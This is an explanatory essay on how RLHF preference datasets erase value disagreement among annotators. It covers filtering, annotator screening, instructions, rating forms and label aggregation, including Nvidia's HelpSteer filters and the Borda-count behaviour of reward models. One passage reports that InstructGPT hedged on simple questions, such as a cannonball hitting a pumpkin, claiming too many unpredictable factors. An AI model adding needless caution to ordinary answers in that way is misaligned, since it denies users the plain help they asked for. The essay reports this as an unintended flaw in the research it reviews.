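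Training on this small set raised the Mistral model's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 52.7% to 57.3%. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by GPT-4o, rose from 7.41 to 7.50. On new prompts, GPT-4o rated its answers better than those of a model trained on 10,000 ordinary pairs 50% of the time and worse 27% of the time; the rest were ties. But the Mistral model's mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, and a Llama model trained the same way fell slightly on MT-Bench, from 7.85 to 7.80.

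Agreement among the evaluators means that a response is good or bad in all three respects, which is little evidence that people would agree about it. If a condolence tells the user that their mother is with God, one evaluator might give it 8 for helpfulness while another gives it 4 for factuality because the claim has no support. The filter would then discard a reply that some people want and others don't. People's priorities matter most for responses that are strong in one respect and weak in another.

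To check diversity, Yao and colleagues sorted the full pool of responses into 200 clusters by meaning. The kept responses covered 184 clusters, compared with 187 for a random selection of the same size, and repeated one another's wording slightly more. That is a small loss, but these measures track topic and phrasing, and could stay high even if the filter removed every religious reply. Using a different model as the evaluator replaced more than a quarter of the selected responses but hardly changed the benchmark scores, so a developer can't learn from those scores which viewpoints a filter has removed.

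Four responses to each of 13,559 prompts make 81,354 possible pairs, but only the 742 that match a desirable response with an undesirable one are kept. The desirable responses average 9.2 out of 10 and the undesirable ones 2.4, so if people judged these pairs, their values would seldom determine which response they preferred.

### Keeping what models disagree on

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, start from the opposite rule. They gave questions about images to four models and kept only the questions on which the models failed to reach a consensus, because such cases are often complex or ambiguous. This might seem to be the filter that a developer interested in conflict should want. But its purpose is to find hard questions, and the next steps remove any dispute about the answers. Other models write a checklist for each question, with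 instructions to leave no room for subjective interpretation. An AI judge scores new responses against it, and a pair survives only if

r(preferred) − r(rejected) ≥ δ

where r is the checklist score and δ is a minimum gap. From the surviving pairs for each question, Yu and colleagues take up to four with the largest gaps. On three tests of reading charts, diagrams and other images, the average score rose from 81.1 to 82.7.

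Disagreement among models often reflects differences in skill. Models can disagree about a chart because one of them misread a bar, even though people who look at the chart carefully will agree. Agreement among models is also weak evidence that people agree, because models answer so alike. People divide over the grieving user's prompt, but at the 4% rate of religious replies assumed earlier, four models would usually all give secular replies. A filter that selects for differences in outlook would then discard the prompt as settled.

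A developer who wants to record value conflicts can select pairs whose replies express conflicting values. If the candidates were written to express particular values, the developer already knows which pairs conflict and can show annotators the one with the closest quality scores. In the first version of the set of four, that is the religious reply with a score of 6 and the secular reply with a score of 7. In the earlier illustration with 60% coverage, selecting pairs this way would double the number of differing comparisons from 150 to 300. Such pairs would exaggerate how often people disagree, so the developer would also need a random sample of unfiltered pairs and a record of which rule selected each comparison.

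## Who labels the comparisons, and what they are told to judge

Disagreement over whether a religious condolence is better than a secular one can be lost before the labels are combined, even when annotators compare the two directly. The developer may have hired few believers, the instructions may require everyone to apply the same rule, or the form may not let annotators record what they think.

### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

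*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI hired through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork to label data for InstructGPT. OpenAI tested applicants on how well they handled sensitive prompts and how often their labels matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. It wanted people who were alert to harm and to the preferences of different groups. But an applicant could miss the cutoff through carelessness or because their values differed from the researchers', and an agreement score can't be used to distinguish these reasons.

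The effect depends on what is in the test. Suppose it has 100 comparisons, ten of which set a religious reply against a secular one, and the researchers are all secular. Secular applicants match the researchers 77% of the time on all 100 comparisons. Believers also match them 77% of the time on the other ninety, but only 23% of the time on those ten. If applicants need 75 matches to pass, about 73% of secular applicants would pass, compared with about 25% of believers. If believers are 40% of applicants, they would end up as less than a fifth of the team. In the earlier illustration, the chance that three annotators include both sides would fall from 72% to about 45%, and the number of visible splits from 27 to about 17. With only one such comparison in the test, believers would still make up about 39% of the team. InstructGPT's test dealt partly with sensitive material, where values probably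 matter more than in requests for a recipe.

The published agreement rates don't suggest that screening produced an unusually like-minded team. The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired through the same vendors without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the screened annotators predicted the choices of the remaining fifth almost as well as those of the annotators they were trained on (69.6% against 72.4%). But these figures are averages over all kinds of request, so a sharp split on a few religious ones would barely change them. Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim the team was representative. Most of its members were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

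Selecting annotators for agreement became common practice. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, developers screen annotators by how well they agree with each other and with experts. One project began with a group of "super-raters" who agreed closely with experts, then expanded the group step by step. Screening for agreement with other annotators is most likely to exclude members of small minorities. In a population that is 90% secular and 10% religious, a firm believer agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on only 10% of the contested pairs, while a firmly secular annotator agrees on 90%.

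### What developers disclose now

It has become harder to find out who labels the comparisons for commercial models and what they are told to judge. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis which found that the developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information. Three of the items concern data made by people. One covers where the data came from, another covers the workers' instructions, and the third covers their pay, location and protections. The average score across all 100 items was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do.

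Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which applies the same items to OpenAI's o3 model, lists all three as "Not disclosed". In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI states that it and its vendors create data, and that experienced professionals helped produce examples of real-world knowledge work. The form has no question about who compares responses, and OpenAI doesn't mention it in its answers.

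Academic researchers now report how many annotators they used more often than they did a few years ago. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found that about half of the annotation projects it covers from 2018 to 2021 did not report this number, compared with 32% of those from 2022 to 2025. The share of projects that used crowdsourcing fell from 47% to 25% between the two periods.

### One prompt under different instructions

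In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to instruct annotators. In descriptive annotation, annotators are invited to give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they are asked to apply one view, set out in guidelines, whether or not they share it.

Suppose ten annotators, six secular and four religious, compare two replies to "I'm struggling with a loss." The table gives plausible results under each of four instructions.

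| Instruction | Labels | What a split would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the reply you would want yourself | 6 secular, 4 religious | People want different things |
| Choose the reply this user would want | Mostly secular, since the user mentions no faith | People guess differently about the user |
| Choose the more helpful reply | Perhaps 6 secular, 4 religious | Either of the above, or different ideas of "helpful" |
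| Choose the reply that does not assume a religion | 10 secular | Someone misread the rule, or the rule is unclear |

The first instruction is descriptive and the last is prescriptive. Under the prescriptive instruction, the labels no longer show the disagreement about faith, although four of the ten annotators would still prefer the other reply. The annotators may now disagree about something new, such as whether "may you find peace" assumes a religion. If the rule had instead favored spiritual comfort, the same ten people would all have chosen the religious reply.

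Much preference data comes from instructions that mix set rules with annotators' own judgement. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to infer what the user wanted, follow detailed instructions, and otherwise use their best judgement. Röttger and colleagues consider such mixtures the worst option, because the labels are neither a survey of people's views nor a consistent application of one view.

Their experiment shows how much the instructions matter. Sixty people, randomly divided into three groups of 20, judged the same 200 Twitter posts, on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

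| What the group had to decide | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally found the post hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Whether it met the criteria, with a short definition only | 73% | 0.15 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, those with detailed guidelines presumably held views as varied as everyone else's, but their labels don't show that variation. The short definition had no such effect, even though the third group answered the same question about criteria as the second. Its members seem to have relied on their own opinions instead.

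Guidelines also remove disagreement that has nothing to do with values. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded political texts for whether they dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. When they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. They recoded the same texts, so practice may explain part of the rise, but the clearer definitions are the more obvious reason. When agreement rises after a rewrite, a developer therefore can't tell how much of the lost disagreement was confusion and how much was a conflict of values.

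Instructions can shape a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. OpenAI also told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same annotator could therefore prefer one of two replies to a harmful request when labelling training data and the other in the final evaluations.

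Prescriptive annotation is the right choice when a developer needs one particular behaviour and has good reason to settle it in advance. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a social media company that has to apply its content policy consistently. Two other cases are factual accuracy, since a widely held belief can be false, and refusing to explain how to build a weapon. Disagreement then helps with quality control, because it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Outsiders can also read a written rule and object to it, which they can't do with the unstated opinions of 40 contractors.

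Prescriptive labels, which annotators give by following a rule, can't show whether people accept the rule. Ten annotators who follow a rule to pick the secular condolence produce the same labels whether they all approve of the rule or four of them find it cold. A developer who needs the rule could ask other annotators which response they prefer themselves, using a random sample of the same pairs. This would measure how many people disagree with the rule's choice, at a small fraction of the cost of labelling everything twice.

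### Which answers the form allows

An annotator with a clear opinion also needs a form that can record it. The next table shows how five people who read both condolences would fill in four kinds of form.

| The annotator's view | Forced choice | Choice or "tie" | Choice or "neither is acceptable" | Each reply rated acceptable or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the secular reply, rejects the religious one | Secular | Secular | Secular | Only secular acceptable |
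| Prefers the secular reply, accepts both | Secular | Secular | Secular | Both acceptable |
| Prefers the religious reply, accepts both | Religious | Religious | Religious | Both acceptable |
| Likes both equally | Random | Tie | Random | Both acceptable |
| Rejects both equally | Random | Tie | Neither | Neither acceptable |

None of the four forms distinguishes all five people. Forced choice makes the last two guess, which adds noise. With a "tie" button they no longer have to guess, but the person who rejects both replies gives the same answer as the one who likes both. A "neither is acceptable" button separates them, but the person who merely prefers the secular reply still gives the same answer as the one who can't accept the alternative. Acceptability ratings separate those two but lose the mild disagreement between the second and third people.

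A choice with a "tie" button, together with an acceptability rating for each reply, distinguishes all five but takes three clicks instead of one. The extra clicks matter because they show whether people who disagree would still accept the same reply. When one person mildly prefers the secular reply and another the religious one, either reply will do for both. But if each rejects the other's favourite, the developer has to disappoint someone or find a third reply. A forced choice records one vote each way in both cases.

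For InstructGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses to a prompt. Annotators also rated the quality of single responses from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response was inappropriate for a customer assistant or expressed a moral judgement. But the reward model learned only from the rankings. The question about moral judgement recorded only whether a response expressed one, and people can agree that it does while disagreeing about whether it should.

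Xu and colleagues recommend combining different forms of feedback. They cite research in which comparisons tended to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses, and another study in which reward models trained on a mix of comparisons, ratings and descriptive feedback did better than those trained on only one kind.

When a rating form has no option for an objection, such as a believer's view that a machine shouldn't talk about God, raters can record it only in free text.

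### When a model does the labelling

An AI annotator that labels by a written document is doing prescriptive annotation. The document could be OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. In an example from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A reply that sets out the plan complies with the Spec, and one that first asks the user to justify the business ethically violates it. Many people would probably prefer the second reply, but an AI annotator that applied the Spec correctly would always choose the first, so even a thousand of its labels would not record the disagreement.

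OpenAI says it trains and tests its models against the Spec, which isn't the same as having a model label pairs by it. But when a model does label pairs by such a document, people's disagreements can affect the labels only while the document is being written. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec. Dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI has also made many changes in response to public feedback, so the public's disagreements can count too. But an outsider who objects to the tobacco example can only try to get the text changed, and if that fails, the objection won't affect any labels based on it.

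OpenAI acknowledges that there is often no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on, and that intelligence alone doesn't settle moral trade-offs. It reports that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. That is a good way to write a rule, but consensus among one company's staff is weak evidence that other people would agree.

A developer could instead ask a model to predict how people would divide. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. For each item, a model estimated the share of people, p, who would give a certain label. The value p(1 − p) measures how divided people are, from 0 when they all agree to 0.25 when they split evenly. The researchers checked whether the predicted values correlated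 with the real ones.

For hate speech, the best correlation among these models was 0.46. For preferences between chatbot responses, taken from HelpSteer2, it was 0.23, so the predictions accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how divided people were. Small models fine-tuned on human labels did better than the large ones on hate speech, with a correlation of up to 0.55, but on the chatbot preferences their correlation was almost zero.

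Ni and colleagues also tested the items that divided people most, where the minority was between a third and a half of the annotators. On the chatbot preferences, the best large model's estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average. Someone who answered "50%" every time could never be off by more than 17 points. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models weren't told that all the items were contested, but it shows how poorly they estimated these splits.

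On the contested items, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers came closer to the human split than comparable chat models in only 18% of matched comparisons. In a sample of 40 hate speech and emotion items, the researchers found that these models usually answered as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. Running a model many times and counting its answers is also no substitute for asking a range of people, since asking the model directly for a percentage nearly always worked better. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may predict splits more accurately.

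Differences between models are more informative, at least when the task is to apply a rule. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models, some of them from 2026, code texts for 14 political science studies, using the same instructions as the three human coders. In the studies where the coders agreed more, two randomly chosen models gave different labels 7.5% of the time on texts where the coders were unanimous and 25% of the time on texts where they disagreed. The models also agreed with these coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and better than 165 crowdworkers did.

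This is good evidence for using AI annotators to apply a clear standard, and for sending people the items on which models disagree. It doesn't apply to personal preferences. Nakamura and colleagues asked what a codebook implied about a text, so disagreement between models was a sign of unclear wording in the codebook or the text. The two condolences are clearly worded, so models could easily agree on the secular one even though people disagree about which is better.

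## Combining labels: how a split becomes a single answer

Suppose a mixed group of annotators splits over which of the two condolences is the better response to the grief prompt. The developer then has conflicting labels for one pair, but most training methods need a single winner. Depending on how the developer combines the labels, the dataset records the split, records only a winner, or leaves the pair out.

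### Nvidia's filter, label by label

Wang and colleagues documented all of this step for Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference, which makes it an unusually clear example. Annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, so they had to choose a side. A pair entered the training data only if its three most similar labels were within two points of each other and their average didn't round to zero.

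The paper gives two examples, one for each test a pair can fail. In the first, four annotators answer −3, −1, 2 and 3, so two prefer each response. The closest three labels are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. In the second, the labels are −1, −1 and 1. They span exactly two points and pass the first test, but their average of −0.33 rounds to zero. This pair doesn't reach the training data either, although two of the three annotators preferred the same response.

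On this scale, the two tests together keep a pair in the training data exactly when its three most similar labels all favour the same response. Labels that favour the same response are never more than two points apart and never average to zero. Labels that favour different responses either span more than two points or are a mix of −1s and 1s, whose average rounds to zero. The tests removed 10% of tasks and then 22% of the rest, about 30% in all, because those tasks' three most similar labels disagreed about which response was better.

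The effect of a dissenting label depends on how many annotators labelled the same pair. If three annotators split two to one, the pair is discarded. If five split three to two, the pair is usually kept, but the two minority labels are discarded. For example, labels of 3, 3, 2, −2 and −3 are reduced to 3, 3 and 2, which average 2.67. This rounds to 3, the strongest preference on the scale, even though two of the five annotators clearly preferred the other response.

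The rule can also determine which reply wins. Suppose three annotators mildly prefer the secular condolence (1, 1, 1) and two strongly prefer the religious one (−3, −3). Nvidia's method gives 1, so the secular reply wins, but a plain average of all five labels gives −0.6, which rounds to −1, so the religious reply wins.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same procedure on a much larger scale, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. It also removed a pair if any annotator said neither response was valid. Its safety filter covered responses as well as prompts, and removed profanity, bias and stereotypes along with illegal content.

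They explain that a wide spread of labels suggests either that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. A developer has good reason to remove careless labels, but that reason doesn't extend to subjective tasks, because the same paper justifies human feedback by pointing to judgements that nobody can verify, such as whether a story is engaging. If one reader strongly prefers a slow story and another strongly prefers a fast one, the filter deletes that pair of stories.

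The public HelpSteer3 data include the pairs that average zero, although the researchers didn't train on them. Someone with the dataset can therefore find mild splits, such as between −1 and 1, but not strong splits among three people, such as between −3 and 3. The final preferences also differ by vendor. Those from Scale AI's annotators cluster around 2 and −2, while those from Translated, which supplied the multilingual data, cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. If training explains the difference, the same division of opinion could appear as a zero in one vendor's data and be missing from the other's.

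### How much of the kappa comes from the filter

Filtering raised the weighted kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference from 0.489 to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.890.

Imagine three annotators who never read the responses and pick one of the six options at random. Their raw kappa is 0. One task in four happens to get three labels on the same side, and only those tasks survive. Within a surviving task, the squared difference between two labels averages 4/3. Between labels from different surviving tasks, it averages 28/3. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the two:

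1 − (4/3) / (28/3) = 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86

(It is 0.77 if −1 and 1 count as one step apart, since the scale has no zero.) Filtering can therefore give purely random ratings a kappa that researchers usually call strong. Nvidia's annotators were far from random, but the evidence for that is the raw figure of 0.489, not the filtered one. HelpSteer3 credits its high kappa partly to removing outliers and high-disagreement samples, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

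The share of tasks that survive would be more informative, but only if reported with the number of labels per task. Three random labels pass a quarter of the time, while five nearly always pass because at least three must fall on the same side.

Nvidia filtered its data because Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid training on tasks where they couldn't confidently estimate the "ground-truth preference". They had seen 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on three noisy earlier datasets score at most 60% on a test of hard chat comparisons (guessing gives 50%), while one trained on the original HelpSteer2 ratings scored above 80%. Their best reward model trained on the new preference data scored 94.1 on RewardBench, first among more than 140 models in October 2024. A Llama model tuned with it also came first on Arena Hard, a test of chat ability, with 85.0. The HelpSteer3 reward models reached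 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the previous best.

These are strong results, and a developer who wants a better coding assistant should take them seriously. But they reflect the prompts, the annotators and the training method as well as the filter. RewardBench also counts only one response to each item as correct, so learning that a third of people would choose the other one does not raise a reward model's score.

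### Voting on facts and voting on values

Removing outliers or taking a majority vote makes sense if the annotators are all trying to detect the same thing. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) connects this approach to epistemic voting, the study of voting rules that recover a true answer from imperfect reports. If each annotator is independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three annotators and 84% with five.

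The arithmetic is the same when there is no true answer. If 70% of people want a secular condolence and 30% a religious one, the majority of five randomly chosen people will prefer the secular reply 84% of the time. The extra 14 percentage points would be a gain in accuracy on a factual question, but on a question of values they exaggerate the size of the larger group.

The next table is for the earlier population, 60% secular and 40% religious, on the assumption that everyone holds their view equally firmly. The last column is the gap between the two replies' scores that best fits the labels under the Bradley-Terry model.

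| Rule | Pairs that reach training | Won by the secular reply | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts separately | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 65% | 0.6 |
| Majority of five | 100% | 68% | 0.8 |
| Nvidia's filter with three labels | 28% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Nvidia's filter with five labels | 100% | 68% | 0.8 |

With three labels, Nvidia's filter discards most of the contested pairs and triples the gap on the rest. Under a majority vote, adding annotators makes the larger camp look even larger, although more annotators are supposed to give a more accurate picture of opinion.

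Combining labels also does not remove errors that annotators share. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of tasks and the first won 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour the response they read last. If annotators do favour the last response, averaging the labels of five annotators does not remove that bias.

One alternative is a soft label, which records the distribution of answers instead of a winner, such as 60% secular and 40% religious. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that soft labels can preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. They are imprecise when few people label each item, since three annotators can produce only 0, 33, 67 or 100%. They also can't show whether people firmly disagree with each other or are individually unsure.

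*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that models trained on hard majority-vote labels from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, were overconfident on posts that annotators disagreed about. The paper suggests that reward models trained on combined preferences have the same problem, but only as a hypothesis, because it tested one boundary in one dataset with one family of models. Three annotators per post were also too few to show whether a dissenter had a different standard or had misread the post.

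A majority vote loses more of some groups' distinctive judgements than others'. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models of how different demographic groups judge safety with a model of the majority vote. Women, white people, college graduates and Gen Z lost less of their distinctive judgements than other groups did. Each was the largest group in its category, so the majority vote already resembled its views. The paper proposes adding the missing groups' rules to the majority's. But these rules can only make a response count as more unsafe, so adding them doesn't help a group that finds the majority too cautious.

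*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and has a model learn each group's labels. On subjective tasks, this predicted labels better than majority voting or a separate model for each annotator. The groups' predictions still have to be combined into one answer, so the method postpones the decision about how to resolve disagreements.

### What different rules do to a trained model

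Ali, Zhao and colleagues report the most direct experiment on these rules in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to prompts about gender, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Each response had about three raters, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

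The researchers trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings with direct preference optimization, changing only how they handled disagreement. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, then scored how toxic the models' answers were.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
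| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement among raters is meaningful information and that inclusive methods also make models safer.

The figures support the narrower conclusion that discarding ratings hurt, since averaging also turns several ratings into one but did about as well as keeping them all. The rules leave very different amounts of data. Keeping everything gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while all raters agreed on only about 15% of the 1,761 responses, so the result in the last row may be due more to a small training set than to consensus. A toxicity score also can't show whose standard of toxicity a model has learned, which is what matters to a minority that lost the vote.

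The experiment shows that a seemingly technical choice, how to combine ratings, can matter more than the choice of raters. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084.

The rating scale had a smaller effect. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. But participants used only the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their answers to the shorter ones. The extended version of the paper (2025) acknowledges that this may not preserve the answers' meaning. The yes-or-no version also dropped every neutral answer, and people given only two options might have answered differently.

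### The reward model as a voting rule

A developer can skip these rules and train on every label separately. Training still combines the labels, because the reward model gives each response one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training then ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count.

In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for each rival that a voter places lower. The equivalent for responses is the average win rate, which is how often people choose a response over each of the others, averaged over those others. The response with the highest average win rate can differ from both the majority-vote winner and the response with the highest average satisfaction.

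Suppose there are three condolence messages: a well-written secular letter, a well-written religious letter and a clumsy sermon. Secular people, 60% of the population, prefer them in that order. Believers like the religious letter best, then the sermon, then the secular letter. The table gives each group's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reply | Secular people (60%) | Believers (40%) | Average satisfaction | Average win rate |
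|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular letter | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 60% |
| Religious letter | 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 70% |
| Clumsy sermon | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 20% |

The secular letter has the highest average satisfaction, and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But the religious letter comes first by Borda count, because it wins 40% of comparisons with the secular letter and every comparison with the sermon.

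The proof uses the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, each response's predicted win rates have the same total as its actual win rates. The religious letter actually wins 40% of the time against the secular letter and 100% against the sermon, a total of 1.4. The fitted scores predict 58% and 82%, which also total 1.4. Since a higher score raises a response's predicted total, the response with the largest total must get the highest score. The reward model in this example predicts that people prefer the religious letter to the secular one, although the secular letter won most of their comparisons in the training data.

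The result therefore depends on which other replies are in the set. Without the sermon, the secular letter wins 60 to 40. If the third reply is instead a clumsy secular one that secular people still prefer to anything religious, the secular letter's average win rate rises to 80% and the religious letter's falls to 40%. This case is probably more common, because models write mostly secular condolences by default. Weak replies from one side can help that side's best reply, even if nobody would choose the weak ones.

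The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Real pipelines violate the last assumption when they select pairs by quality or uncertainty. If people compared the two letters with each other far more often than with the sermon, the scores would move toward the result of that direct comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, apart from some unusual cases, the Borda count gives the same ranking as average satisfaction if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition is plausible when the departures come from random inattention, but it fails for the condolences, because believers consistently rate both religious replies higher than secular people do.

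Their example of a failure is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. Training on comparisons leads the chatbot to leave it out, although including it would do more good on average. The researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that intense preferences should always win.

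Annotators can also get a result they prefer under the Borda count by lying. If the secular annotators in the example claimed to prefer the sermon to the religious letter, the religious letter's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, and the secular letter would win with 60%. Annotators would need to know or guess which replies were competing, so an organised group could do this more easily than a lone crowdworker.

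Giving annotators different instructions can have the same effect as using annotators with different preferences. In Anthropic's HH dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and the combined data don't include which criterion was used for each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, the one trained only on helpfulness labels 52%, and the one trained on both 25%.

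One proposal, distributional preference learning, has the reward model give each response a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop showed that something was missing from the data. Judging responses by the low end of their range cut the preference for harmful answers to 13% in the best case, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. But inconsistent annotators can produce a wide range as easily as conflicting values can, so developers can use the method to find responses to examine, but not to determine what the disagreement is about.

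### When several answers are acceptable

Every rule so far assumes that the developer needs one winner per prompt. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers discard by assuming this. It opens with the question of when Malaysia became independent. A reply can say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both answers are defensible, and which one seems natural may depend on where someone grew up.

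Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. For each prompt, three people read three responses and marked each one as acceptable or not, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three people accepted more than one response. A rule that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

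However, the 79% doesn't by itself show that the extra responses reflect distinct cultural outlooks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-accepted response, so the 79% is what one would expect from fairly tolerant raters. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct outlooks, but Chua and colleagues present them as illustrations.

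They also report that picking a single winner for each prompt made one response position look dominant. Position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although a majority accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. But 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner, so tie-breaking could account for much of A's lead.

The sample is tiny, and Chua and colleagues don't offer it as a survey of Malaysia. The study is useful because it let people accept more than one response, and they did so 70% of the time. If they had been forced to choose between two acceptable replies, the data would have shown a split or a winner even though people accepted both. So a dataset that records only the winning response can hide a real conflict on one prompt and suggest one that doesn't exist on another.

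### Keeping the reasons: CoVal

OpenAI has tried to preserve more of people's opinions. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to prompts on which the best behaviour may be subjective. Each prompt had four responses, three of them written to cover different opinions on how to answer. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

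OpenAI changed parts of the Spec in response. It focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements to later research, though it acknowledged that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone". This makes sense for revising one document, but it means a view could influence the Spec only if enough participants already shared it.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the participants' reasons from the same study. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each participant had rated six criteria from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this), and could add their own. Language models helped remove criteria that were irrelevant, unclear, contradictory or too subjective to apply. That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

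The dataset's full set keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, including those that conflict. For the core set, a language model and human reviewers merged duplicates and chose up to four highly rated criteria that were compatible with each other.

One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage to several wives, in rural Senegal. In the full set, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The core set includes a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but not the Islamic context. In another prompt, a manager wants to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without being sued. The full set includes both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold, and the core set includes neither.

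Hitzig and colleagues tested how well each set of criteria predicts people's rankings. For 140 of the prompts, 982 people ranked three responses: the crowd's earlier favourite and two rewrites of it. The researchers scored the responses by each set and counted how often the scores ordered two responses as the crowd did.

| Test | Full set | Core set |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's order, new responses | 75% | 76% |
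| Individual choices, new responses | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |
| Crowd's order, original responses | 61% | 58% |

Dropping the conflicting criteria did not worsen the match to the crowd's order on the new responses. But that order came from averaging each response's position across everyone's rankings, which is again a Borda count. Averaging had already removed the minority's order from the target, so a set of criteria could lose every minority view and still match it. Both sets did much worse at predicting what individuals chose. The new responses were also all versions of one favourite and probably differed little in outlook. The full set did three points better on the original responses, which a model wrote from simulated viewpoints. Conflicting criteria should help most there, but the difference is small, and the people who rated the criteria had already seen those responses.

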